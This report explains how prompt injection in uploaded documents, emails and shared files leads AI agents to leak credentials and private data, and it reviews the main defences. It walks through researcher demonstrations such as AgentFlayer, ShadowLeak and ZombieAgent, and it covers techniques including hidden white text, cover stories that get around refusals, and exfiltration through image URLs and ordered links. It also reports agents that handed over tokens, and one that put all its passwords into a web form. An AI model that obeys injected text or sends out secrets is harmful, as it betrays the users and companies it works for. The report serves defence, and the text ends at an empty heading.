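# Credential theft from AI agents through uploaded documents, and the defences against it

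## Agents, connectors, credentials and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, together with the software that runs those calls and returns the results. Companies link agents to mailboxes, file stores, code repositories and accounting systems. Most of these links depend on a credential, which is a secret such as a password, key or token that proves the right to use a service. Anyone who can get an agent to read their text can try to steer the agent. A document that a user uploads may contain instructions meant for the model and hidden from the human reader, and an agent that follows them may send out credentials, other secrets or private files. Security researchers call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of a system to a place the attacker can read.

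An employee in a company's accounts department might upload a supplier's PDF invoice and ask an agent to check it and enter it in the books. The agent is connected to the company's file store and accounting system. To do the job, it must read the PDF, the matching purchase order and contract in the file store, and the supplier's record in the accounting system. It must also write a draft bill for a person to approve, send requests to the two services, and send the employee a short report. The job does not require it to email the supplier, open a web address, change anyone's bank details or look inside the payroll folder. Whether it *could* do those things depends mostly on how its builders set it up.

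### How an agent runs a task

The model itself only produces text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes how the surrounding software runs tools for the model. The software sends the model the user's message and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a tool for fetching a file and the purchase order number it needs. The software runs the operation, then sends the model a new request containing the earlier messages, the tool call and the result. This cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool request. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the cycle on its own servers, but the order of events is the same.

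A model's context is all the text it reads at one step. This includes the tool descriptions, which OpenAI's software inserts into the system message, the opening text in which a developer sets out the model's task, according to the company's guide to function calling. By the time the invoice agent drafts its bill, the context holds the developer's rules, the tool descriptions, the employee's request, the full text of the supplier's PDF and whatever came back from the file store. Unless the software trims the conversation, the PDF's text stays there for every later step, so a sentence on its second page can influence a tool call made much later. But a tool call takes effect only when software runs it, and that software can block the call.

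### Connectors and the credentials behind them

A connector is a link that lets an agent read from or act in an outside service. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links. The user's application creates one client for each server, and each server offers the model tools and data (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server can be a program on the user's own machine or a remote service. OpenAI also built its own connectors for services such as Dropbox, Gmail and SharePoint, but it has deprecated them for models released after 1 September 2026 and points developers to MCP servers instead. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* quotes Intuit, a maker of accounting software, in support of the standard, so an accounting connector is a realistic example.

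The simplest credential for a connector is an API key, a long string that a service issues to a developer or an account and that typically works until someone revokes it. With OAuth, a standard for delegated access, the employee instead logs in to the file store once and approves a list of permissions. An authorization server then issues an access token, which the software attaches to its calls. Access tokens usually expire, so the software may also receive a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens without another login. In Model Context Protocol (2026), the authorization server likewise issues the tokens and the MCP server accepts them.

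API keys and most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, without further proof of identity. Model Context Protocol (2025), an earlier revision of the standard, requires the client to send the access token with every HTTP request, even within one session. Someone who copies the token can call the service directly from any computer until the token expires or its owner cancels it. In *How does OAuth support work in the Responses API?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one reply gives the example of an API key for Stripe, the payments company, in a field that could also hold a user's OAuth token. The reply adds that developers using this interface must obtain and refresh the user's token themselves, which leaves the refresh token in their own systems.

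The damage a stolen token can do depends on its scope, the set of operations and resources it permits. Scopes are often broader than the task requires. OpenAI's connector needs permission to read every site and file the employee can open in order to search SharePoint, even though the invoice agent needs only a purchase order and a contract. The Gmail tools that only search and read messages require a scope called "gmail.modify".

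An agent can leak its connector's credential only if it can access it, and designs differ widely in how much access they allow. OpenAI has developers pass the token in a field separate from the prompt. Its interface does not store the value or include it in the response, so the token does not have to appear in the context. For servers that run on the user's own machine, the Model Context Protocol recommends taking credentials from the environment, the settings that an operating system passes to a program when it starts. An agent that can also run commands on that machine may be able to print those credentials. Some developers paste a key directly into the prompt, where the agent can read it.

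### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Simon Willison, a software developer who has catalogued prompt injection attacks for years, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that he coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a web form. He uses it for the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. He distinguishes this from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its maker forbids, and says that developers who confuse the two dismiss both as an embarrassment for the vendor. Prompt injection against an agent that holds a company's files harms the company.

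In direct prompt injection, the attacker types text that overrides the developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the agent will read while working for somebody else, and may never interact with the agent. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They pointed out that a stranger can write part of the prompt once an application retrieves outside text, whereas earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the user. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built on GPT-4.

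They also listed ways to deliver an injection. An attacker can plant it on a web page or in a code repository for the model to retrieve, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it in. A short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Web page text invisible to visitors still worked on Bing Chat when a user opened the page beside it. An uploaded invoice fits this list because the attacker can write the injection into the document, possibly in white text on a white background, and an employee then uploads it.

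A language model cannot simply ignore instructions that come from a PDF, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes, and its basic operation is to predict the next one. With a database, by contrast, a programmer can stop SQL injection by using a parameterised query, which sends the command and the user's data separately so that the database never runs the data as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such separation to enforce. It gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview.

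Developers can put tags around untrusted text, and AI labs can train models to give the developer's instructions priority. Both measures help, but the model reads the tags as part of the same sequence as the untrusted text. Training makes the model more likely to follow the developer's instructions, without the guarantee that a parameterised query gives against SQL injection. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate the vulnerability completely.

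Models do not obey every injected instruction, and whether they do can depend on its wording. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a secret token and a web page to process. Ten kinds of plainly worded attack all failed to extract the token. When the demand was reworded to call the token an "integrity signature" that the page's format supposedly required, the model sent it in all 20 trials. Five paraphrases of that demand had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Across all the reworded attacks, removing the rule that told the model to keep the token confidential raised the success rate only from 31.9% to 38.1%, a difference within the experiment's noise. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model treated the injected text as part of its task, so the attack did not need to overcome a refusal. The experiment is good evidence that wording can affect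 resistance. It is poor evidence of how often current products fail, because it tested a single-step agent on a model that is now old, and the ChatGPT product resisted the attack in all 48 valid trials.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for a closely related failure, the confused deputy, long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from about 1977 at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for his debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and the compiler overwrote the billing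 file.

No one had broken in, and every check worked as designed. According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone without that authority tricks into acting for him. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. Under this scheme, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

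The invoice agent is in much the same position. Its request for a payroll file reaches the file store with a valid token, and nothing in the request shows that a supplier's PDF prompted it. The agent is worse off than the compiler in one respect, because text in a PDF can change what the agent sets out to do, whereas the customer could choose only a file name and the compiler's code stayed fixed. David C therefore calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to assume that it will sometimes be confused and to limit the damage.

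### When an injection becomes a theft

Willison identifies three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the agent can access private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data outside. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. He regards this as the only dependable protection for people who combine tools themselves, and he is scornful of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying.

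The third condition is easy to meet. Any tool that makes a web request meets it, as does a link that the user clicks or a chat window that loads an image from an address the model has written. OpenAI's guide describes a web page that instructs the model to look up a customer in the company's records and put the customer's email address into a URL. Fetching that URL discloses the email address, even though the customer-records tool is read-only. The invoice agent has to meet the first two conditions to do its work. It does not need to meet the third, but it may well do so if someone left a web tool switched on.

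Willison's conditions are about data theft, but an attacker may want something else. If an instruction in the PDF gets the agent to replace the supplier's bank account number in the accounting system with the attacker's, the supplier's next payment goes to the attacker. This attack requires untrusted content and permission to write, but no data has to leave the company.

### Three different outcomes

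News of "credential theft" from agents tends to run together three outcomes that call for different responses.

In the first outcome, the connector's own credential leaks. Rahman and Kim demonstrated this in a laboratory experiment. The agent held a session token that it was allowed to send to one trusted host, and the poisoned page got it to send the token elsewhere. The token was a dummy, and the tools only recorded the calls. With the invoice agent, the attacker would obtain the token for the file store or the accounting system. He could then query the service himself, without the agent, within the token's scope and for as long as the token lasts. Credential brokers are designed to prevent this by adding the token to a request only after the request has left the agent.

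In the second kind of attack, the attacker steals a secret stored in the connected data rather than the connector's own credential. Zenity Labs, a security research group, demonstrated one such attack in 2025, described in Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*. It targeted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which was connected to the ticket system Jira. Many companies automatically turn customers' support emails into Jira tickets, so an outsider could write one. The ticket contained instructions to search the code for a "rotten apple", described as a long string beginning with "eyJ", the opening characters of a common type of access token, and to send it to a web address. Willison explains that the odd wording was used because models often refuse a plain request to steal API keys. At least some of the time, the agent found the token and sent it. The 2025 demonstration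 against ChatGPT's connectors, which targeted API keys in a user's Google Drive, was also this kind of attack. In the invoice example, the secret might be a bank password that a colleague once saved in a spreadsheet. Cancelling the file store's token afterwards would not stop the attacker from using that password.

In the third case, the agent misuses its access and no credential leaks. Superhuman, an email application, had an AI feature that could summarise a user's recent mail. Instructions in one untrusted email led it to submit the contents of dozens of other emails, including financial, legal and medical messages, to a Google Form that the attacker controlled. Superhuman issued a fix. The feature already had legitimate access for every step, so a shorter-lived or better-hidden token would not have prevented the attack. The altered bank account number is also a misuse of access, but it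 created a false record instead of leaking data.

Some cases are hard to classify. In May 2026 Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent with access to a user's OneDrive files. OneDrive can create download links that need no login, and an injected instruction could cause the agent to leak those links to an attacker. The attack doesn't expose the connector's token or rely on a password stored in a file. But anyone who has a link can use it, so each link is a bearer credential for one file, created by the agent during the attack.

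## How a poisoned document extracts a secret

In August 2025, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* showed that a file could make ChatGPT search a user's Google Drive for API keys and send them to an attacker. The user only had to upload the file and ask for a summary. OpenAI has since patched the flaw, and later attacks on ChatGPT differ mainly in how they send the data out.

The stolen keys were ones the user had saved in Drive, so revoking the OAuth token that connected ChatGPT to Drive would not have disabled them.

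### How the file reaches the agent

People routinely upload documents that somebody else wrote, because they want a summary or an answer without reading them in full. An attacker outside the organisation can send someone a poisoned document. Zenity Labs also considers a malicious employee, who could add hidden instructions to many long, ordinary-looking internal files and wait for a colleague to upload one.

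The victim may not need to upload anything. According to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*, the attacker only had to share the document with the victim. Once the file was in the victim's Drive, a harmless request to summarise a recent meeting could trigger the hidden instructions. Zenity's own post describes only the upload, but the shared-file version is plausible because a connector's search results enter the context just as an uploaded file does. If it works, telling employees not to upload strange files does little to protect a company whose staff accept shared files from outsiders.

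Some agents also work in a folder on the user's own computer, which can contain a poisoned file. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reports such an attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

### Why the agent reads text that people cannot see

A PDF contains instructions for drawing characters on a page, including their position, size and colour. Software that extracts the text usually keeps only the characters. A sentence in tiny white letters on a white background is invisible on the screen, but after extraction it looks like any other sentence. Zenity hid its instructions this way. Instructions in emails can also be hidden, for example, in HTML comments or with zero-width characters. The security company Barracuda found both methods in use, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing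 Emails*.

An agent that looked only at a picture of each page would miss white text on a white background. But software makers have good reasons to keep using extracted text, which lets people search a PDF, copy passages from it or have it read aloud.

In November 2026, Howard (2026) tested whether AI agents act on text that a document contains but does not display, reporting the results in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*. He prepared two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical when displayed. The extractable text of one version also contained a sixth problem, a request that the model identify itself, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and a line from *The Shining*. He gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked for a complete answer sheet. Both solved the invisible sixth problem, but neither identified itself, complied with the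 signature request or repeated the line.

Both agents had noticed the discrepancy. Claude noted on its answer sheet that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not instructions, but it solved the problem anyway. Howard ran each model only once on each version, so the test gives no failure rate. It does show that an agent can detect hidden text and still let it expand the task.

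### How the hidden text becomes part of the task

The extracted text joins the user's request and the tool descriptions in the context. In Zenity's attack, the text was written as a new message from the user, who supposedly no longer wanted a summary and urgently needed some API keys for work. It also asked for a short answer that did not mention the search. The researchers included the cover story because ChatGPT tends to resist requests for sensitive information. Rahman and Kim likewise found that a demand worked much better when it was worded to look like part of the job.

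The sixth algebra problem succeeded for a similar reason, I'd expect any reader to notice: solving problems was what the user had asked for.

A hidden instruction for the invoice agent to look up an old contract and quote a number from it would blend in just as well.

ChatGPT then called its Drive search tool. It was now a confused deputy with valid access, so Drive returned the results, including the keys, into its context. The attacker still did not have the keys, because he could not see the conversation. He needed ChatGPT, or the window displaying its answer, to send them in a request to a server whose logs he could read.

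### How displaying an image sends a request

ChatGPT writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. In Markdown, an image is a short description followed by a web address. When the answer arrives, the chat window immediately fetches the image from that address without the user clicking anything, just as a browser loads the images on a web page.

To fetch the picture, the browser sends the server the picture's address. A web address can include extra values after the file name, which websites use for ordinary purposes such as choosing a picture's size. Websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, according to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). If the model has written an API key into the address as one of those values, the key ends up in the server's log, where the attacker reads it. The server can still return a normal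 picture.

This route carries only small amounts of data. The Decoder reports that Zenity's attack could not transfer entire documents. It can still steal credentials, because an API key is usually short enough to fit in one URL.

### Why approving a reputable host was not enough

Zenity's first attempt failed. OpenAI knew that images could leak data, so the chat window sent each image's address to a checking service called url_safe and loaded the image only if the service approved the address. The service rejected the address that the researchers had set up with a free tool for testing web requests.

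They then stored a picture with a large cloud provider, and url_safe accepted its address. The provider lets customers log every request for their files, including any values added to the address. When the victim asked for a summary, the answer included the picture, and loading it put the API keys in the researchers' log.

The provider was reputable, but it rents storage to almost anyone, and its customers can read the log of requests to their storage. Checking the host therefore confirms who runs the server but not who can see the requests, which determines whether the secret leaks. Tenable, another security company, found that the check also always accepted addresses of the search engine Bing, including links that redirected visitors to other websites. A long list of trusted hosts will almost certainly include some that store strangers' files or redirect visitors.

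The Decoder reports that OpenAI quickly patched the specific flaw but that the underlying method remained possible. Zenity Labs does not say how many attempts the attack needed, so the demonstration shows that it could work but not how reliably.

### Slack AI: an earlier leak that needed a click

A year earlier, in August 2024, the security company PromptArmor reported a simpler leak in Slack AI, which answers questions using the messages and documents a user can open in Slack, a workplace chat service. Willison (2024) explains the attack in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*. The victim had an API key in a private channel that the attacker could not read, but the attacker could post instructions in a public channel. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, it followed those instructions and replied with a fake error message containing a link to log in again.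 The link's address contained the key, so clicking it sent the key to the attacker. Willison notes that hidden text in a document imported into Slack might have worked in place of the public message.

This attack worked only if the victim asked about the key and then clicked the link. Zenity's attack required neither step, because ChatGPT searched for keys on the attacker's instructions and the browser loaded the image automatically.

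Slack replied to PromptArmor that all members of a workspace can search its public channels, as intended. This was accurate about the attacker's public message but did not address the key, which was private. Willison concluded that Slack did not yet understand the problem.

A company also cannot rely on its employees not clicking, because Slack and Discord fetch posted links to show a title and a preview image, and that fetch sends the same request as a click. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) relays advice from the security researcher Johann Rehberger that developers whose applications post to Slack can switch the previews off. PromptArmor later found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can use through chat applications, was exposed to this problem by default when used through Telegram.

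### ShadowLeak: a leak from OpenAI's own servers

Image leaks pass through the user's browser, where an employer's security software might spot them. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that avoided the user's browser and targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that reads sources for up to half an hour and then writes a report.

The researchers connected Deep Research to a Gmail account and sent it an email with hidden instructions, disguised as a message about a company restructuring. When the user asked the agent to research the day's emails, it read the message, took an employee's name and address from another email, and opened a URL containing them. The agent's browsing tool ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request never crossed the employer's network and nothing appeared on the user's screen. Radware found no restriction comparable to url_safe on the URLs the agent could open.

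At first, the agent refused a plain request to send out the data, then refused versions presented as a legitimate request from the user. It also recognised the attacker's address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers' final version combined a better cover story with repeated tries and had the agent disguise the data before sending it. They claim a 100% success rate for this version but don't say how many times they ran it.

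The demonstration used an email and took personal details, not credentials. Radware argues that PDF and Word files in Google Drive, Dropbox or SharePoint could carry the same instructions. This is reasonable given how connectors work, but this first study did not test it.

The researchers reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from adding to or otherwise altering the web addresses it received, a restriction that Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* presents as a response to this kind of attack. This rule was better than a list of trusted hosts because it applied to every host, but it still let the model choose which addresses to open.

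### ZombieAgent: fixed addresses and lasting instructions

Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, shows a way around the new rule. The attacker supplied a set of fixed web addresses, and the order in which ChatGPT opened them spelled out the data, so ChatGPT never had to alter an address. The technique is slow, and the published version converted everything to lower case, which would garble many API keys but leave a name or street address readable.

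Radware's researcher Zvika Babo demonstrated a version of the attack in which the victim shared a poisoned document with ChatGPT, which followed the hidden instructions and sent out sensitive data. The attack worked both through requests from OpenAI's servers and through images in the user's browser. The experiment confirmed the earlier study's untested argument that a document could replace the email.

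Another version used a file to add two rules to ChatGPT's memory, the information it keeps about a user between conversations. Whenever the user sent a message, ChatGPT was to read a particular email from the attacker and follow its instructions. It was also to save any sensitive information the user shared. To prevent such attacks, OpenAI had blocked chats from using memory after they had used connectors, and had stopped ChatGPT from opening an attacker's addresses if they came from memory. But a chat could still read memory and then use a connector, and Radware exploited that order. SecurityWeek gives the same account.

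This version is more worrying for a company because an employee who uploaded a supplier's invoice on Monday could leak data from an unrelated chat on Friday. Deleting the invoice would not prevent the leak, since the rules would already be in memory.

Babo reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and the bug-reporting platform reproduced them within four days. Radware says OpenAI fixed them on 16 December but does not explain how.

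OpenAI described its safeguards more fully the following month. Rehberger reports in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that ChatGPT now compares web addresses with OpenAI's own index of the web. It treats newly composed addresses as unsafe and addresses that the user typed as safe. The logic is sound because a page address that was public before the conversation began cannot contain a secret from that conversation.

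This safeguard, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, is meant to detect when information from the conversation would reach a third party. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. The same mechanism covers searches and page visits in Deep Research.

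An attacker may still be able to leak a little data by encoding it in the choice among addresses already in the index, and Embrace The Red notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges this. Where ChatGPT asks for confirmation, the protection also depends on the user reading what it shows. Both weaknesses are much narrower than the one Zenity used.

### Leaks that need no web address

Checks on web addresses do not stop data from leaving through the connected service itself. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how the company Miggo Security demonstrated such an attack on Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker sent a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the user later asked an ordinary question about the day's meetings, Gemini created a new event containing a summary of the user's private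 meetings. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see that event. Google has since fixed the flaw.

A later Zenity demonstration used email to extract data. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes how one click on a manipulated link created a new agent in the victim's ChatGPT account. The agent checked the victim's inbox every five minutes for the attacker's instructions, carried them out through connectors the victim had already authorised, and sent back the results. The attack began with a link rather than a document, and it didn't steal the connectors' tokens because the attacker didn't need them while the agent was working for him.

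The invoice agent could leak a secret in similar ways if its builders are careless. The leak could happen anywhere the agent can write and the supplier can read, such as a shared folder or a comment on a purchase order.

### Evidence of criminal use

The attacks on ChatGPT, Slack AI and Gemini described above were all demonstrations by security researchers. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, says that data thefts occurred before OpenAI's fix. But the entry is poor evidence of a real theft, because it labels its summary as AI-generated and Radware's own post describes only demonstrations.

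Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* reports that criminals on closed forums offer tools for producing poisoned emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. One sample PDF looked like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contained a hidden instruction to email out all the user's spreadsheets. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus scanners, found nothing wrong with it, because it contained no malicious code. However, Proofpoint doubts whether an agent would process text in the part of the file where the instruction was hidden.

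Proofpoint says there have been few attacks so far because tricking people still works well, which gives criminals little reason to change their methods. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) still reported in November that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread.

Google searched for injections in an archive of the public web that covered two to three billion pages a month, leaving out social media, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google explains that many of the matches were harmless examples in research papers and security articles. A small number were attempts to make an AI system send data, and one of these targeted the machine's password file and the folder that normally holds its login keys. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's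 finding that attackers had not yet adopted researchers' 2025 techniques at scale. The scan could not cover files that attackers send privately to a company, so it provides little evidence about poisoned invoices.

In October 2026, Barracuda described a real phishing campaign whose emails carried hidden instructions for AI assistants. The recipient saw an attachment with a password, and opening it would lead to stolen credentials or malware. The instructions could make an assistant summarise the email as genuine or urgent. The injection supports an ordinary phishing attack, so the assistant does not have to send out any data. In another of Barracuda's examples, an invoice email carried a hidden instruction to add a fake task to the summary, telling the employee to change a supplier's payment details. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign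 was.

No case published between October and December 2026 appears to show a document making an agent reveal its connector's own token. A December case involved a cloud service's reply, not a document. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that some Alibaba Cloud error messages contained requests for AI agents to provide the user's login name, the address of the project's code repository and the agent's own instructions. The company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop. The requests did not cover passwords or tokens, and there is no evidence that any agent supplied the requested details.

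*A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from November in which credentials leaked without any reported attacker or injected instruction. A coding agent could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the environment variables on the computer and exposed working passwords stored among them.

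## Why long-lived credentials in prompts and configurations are dangerous

The coding agent had access to the passwords it exposed in November 2026, and they still worked. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* calls a secret static if it is not replaced for long periods, and shared if more than one user or place holds it. Okta, which sells login and identity software, found that the most common ways of giving an agent access to business applications, code repositories and databases expose highly privileged secrets.

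### One pasted key in five stages

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) divide credential exposure into five stages: introduction, propagation, trigger, execution and persistence. They work for Corvic AI, which sells a product that keeps credentials away from agents. The five stages organise known attacks but do not show how often any of them happens.

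Suppose the invoice agent's link to the accounting system keeps failing, so the employee pastes an API key into the chat to let the agent call the system directly. A key can also be introduced through a prompt template, a source file, a tool definition or an MCP server's configuration.

The key starts to spread before the agent makes its first call. Because the key is in the context, the software sends it to the model again at every step. The chat application saves the conversation, and the software around the model may log each request for debugging. An agent with a memory may save the key for later use. If the agent writes a script to call the accounting system, it may put the key in the script, which the employee may later upload to a code repository. If the call fails, the error message may contain the whole request, including the key, and end up in a separate error-tracking service.

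A long-lived credential in a prompt or configuration may leak weeks after someone puts it there. A supplier's PDF could carry a hidden instruction to look for keys, a tool could return a malicious reply, or the model could expose the credential by mistake.

In the execution stage, the attacker or the misled agent uses the key, and the accounting system carries out any request the key permits. The employee needed the key only to draft one bill, but if it also permits changing bank details or deleting records, the attacker can do those things too.

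Every copy of a long-lived key still works after the employee has closed the chat, and even after the company has switched the agent off. Narrow permissions limit the damage while the agent is running, but the copies stop working only when the key expires or is revoked.

### Why deleting the message does not recall the key

An employee who notices the mistake can delete the message, which removes the key from the visible conversation. The log entry, the memory, the script and the error report are separate records, often in separate systems with their own retention rules. Usually nothing links them to the original message, so they remain after it is deleted. Kenney and colleagues point out that designers built these systems to retain and retrieve data, not to keep it secret.

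Some copies stay on the employee's own computer. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, reports that Cursor and Windsurf, two code editors with built-in agents, saved conversation logs in files that every user and program on the machine could read. Trail of Bits ran the tests in April 2025, and the products may have changed since.

Shai-Hulud 2, a malware campaign of November 2025, collected credentials from developers' computers and automated build machines. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analysed 6,943 of those machines and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of almost nine places per secret. Some of the repetition must come from several machines holding the same secret, but the secret's owner would still have had many copies to find.

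Cancelling a key at the service that issued it makes every copy useless at once, including any the owner does not know about. Security teams call this rotation when they also issue a replacement.

### Six places where a credential can sit

Pasting a key into a chat is only one way to give an agent access to it. Where the key is placed determines whether the model reads it immediately or needs a tool call to get it.

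| Place | When the model reads it | Who or what else may read it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | At once, and again at every step | Anyone who can read request logs or gets the model to repeat its instructions |
| Tool definition | At once, if the key is in the part sent to the model | Anyone who can read the tool's source or the request logs |
| MCP configuration file | Only after a tool call that reads the file | Other programs and users on the computer, backup services |
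| Environment variable | Only after a command prints it or a tool's output includes it | Programs that inherit the same settings |
| Other local file | Only after a tool call that reads the file | Malware, backup services, other users |
| Connected document store | Only after a search or fetch through the connector | Everyone with access to the document |

A key in the system prompt or a tool definition can leak even if the agent has no tools to read files, because the model can write the key in an answer. To get a key from the other four places, an attacker first needs a tool call, which software can block. The invoice agent, for instance, doesn't need a command line, so its builders can keep environment variables out of its reach.

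The document store is harder to close off because searching it is part of the agent's job. In its attack on ChatGPT, Zenity took keys from the document store. GitGuardian reports that about 28% of the leaks it handles occur entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack, Jira and Confluence, where people often paste a password because a colleague needs it urgently.

Keeping a key in an MCP configuration file instead of a prompt can hide it from the model, but can leave it badly exposed to other software on the computer. The user's application reads the key from the file and passes it to the MCP server, so the model need not see it. Trail of Bits found that official MCP servers for GitLab, Google Maps and Postgres worked this way. On a Mac, however, any user or program could read the file where Claude Desktop kept these settings. An attacker could therefore get the keys through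 ordinary malware, a flaw in unrelated software or a badly configured backup, without attacking the agent.

Depending on the computer's settings, other users could change as well as read the credential file of a community-built server for the design tool Figma. An attacker could swap in a token for his own Figma account, and the victim would then save confidential designs in that account.

Moving keys out of code and into environment variables often protects them less than developers hope. Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* describes keys that developers had bundled together in settings files or built into software containers. Logs, memory dumps and public collections of containers then exposed the keys. According to Auth0, a login service owned by Okta, the AI agent OpenClaw keeps the tokens for every service in one file that all its add-on skills can read, so a malicious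 calendar skill can take the GitHub token.

Trail of Bits recommends the encrypted credential stores built into Windows and macOS. These protect a key from other programs much better than a plain file does, but not from an agent that has permission to open the store.

### Why an instruction to keep a secret is not an access control

A developer who puts a key in the system prompt may add a line telling the model never to reveal it. That line is only more text in the context, and the model may not follow it. Removing such a line made no clear difference in Rahman and Kim's experiment. With an access control, software outside the model checks who is asking and what they are allowed to do, and refuses unauthorised requests however persuasive the wording.

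OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, also advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep credentials out of it (*LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, 2025). Its beta list of MCP risks begins with hard-coded credentials, long-lived tokens, and secrets kept in a model's memory or in protocol logs. Attackers may retrieve these through prompt injection or from debugging records.

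In tests for Okta, Kirk and Daly (2026, *Phishing the agent*) ran OpenClaw with several underlying models. When asked for the refresh token of a test Gmail account, one agent sent it over the messaging service Telegram. The agent correctly warned that the token was now exposed and that the user should revoke it, but only after putting it in the chat.

In another test, the agent only had to fill in an inquiry form on the website of an invented pie business. Nobody had attacked it or asked for credentials, but it put all the ones it held into the email field, including passwords and a GitHub token. The agent ran on dolphin-mistral:7b, a model without the usual safety restrictions, so this is weak evidence about commercial models.

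Okta's most elaborate test used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It assumed that the user had given OpenClaw full access to a Mac, including the Keychain credential store, and that the attacker had already taken over the Telegram account the user controlled the agent from. The attacker could therefore give orders as the owner, without a poisoned document. The agent was cautious about sending an OAuth token through the chat, but it eventually sent an image containing the token after the researchers split the task into steps that looked less risky and made it lose its record of the earlier ones. Kirk told IT Brew's *How Okta exposed open source AI agents’ security flaws* that manipulating an agent takes "long and slow" work.

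An attacker who controls the owner's Telegram account could already order the agent to read the owner's files, but a stolen token may keep working after the owner has recovered the account and shut the agent down. Kirk and Daly do not report how often the attack succeeds. It would be harder to carry out through a supplier's PDF, since the PDF's author cannot normally restart the agent or hold a long conversation with it.

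### What a stolen token permits outside the session

An attacker working through an agent can use only the agent's tools, the model may refuse his requests, and a person may have to approve the action. With a stolen bearer token, he can call the service directly, without these limits. He can also use permissions for which the agent had no tool. For example, OpenAI's read-only Gmail tools came with permission to change messages.

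An attacker can use one stolen token to collect many more. The *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) from Klue, a software company, describes how an attacker used a previously stolen GitHub token to insert code into Klue's integration service on 11 June 2026. The code collected credentials for other services, including OAuth access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, the customer database service.

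Changing the user's password may not stop this, because an application connected through OAuth never receives the password. It keeps its tokens on its own server, as Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (2026). A new password does not affect those tokens unless the service also cancels the application's grant, which only some services do.

OAuth access tokens usually expire, so a stolen refresh token is the bigger worry. *The modern attack chain*, a Help Net Security column from the security vendor Material, claims that stolen OAuth tokens survive password resets and don't expire, but the claim about expiry is too broad.

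### How many secrets leak, and how long they work

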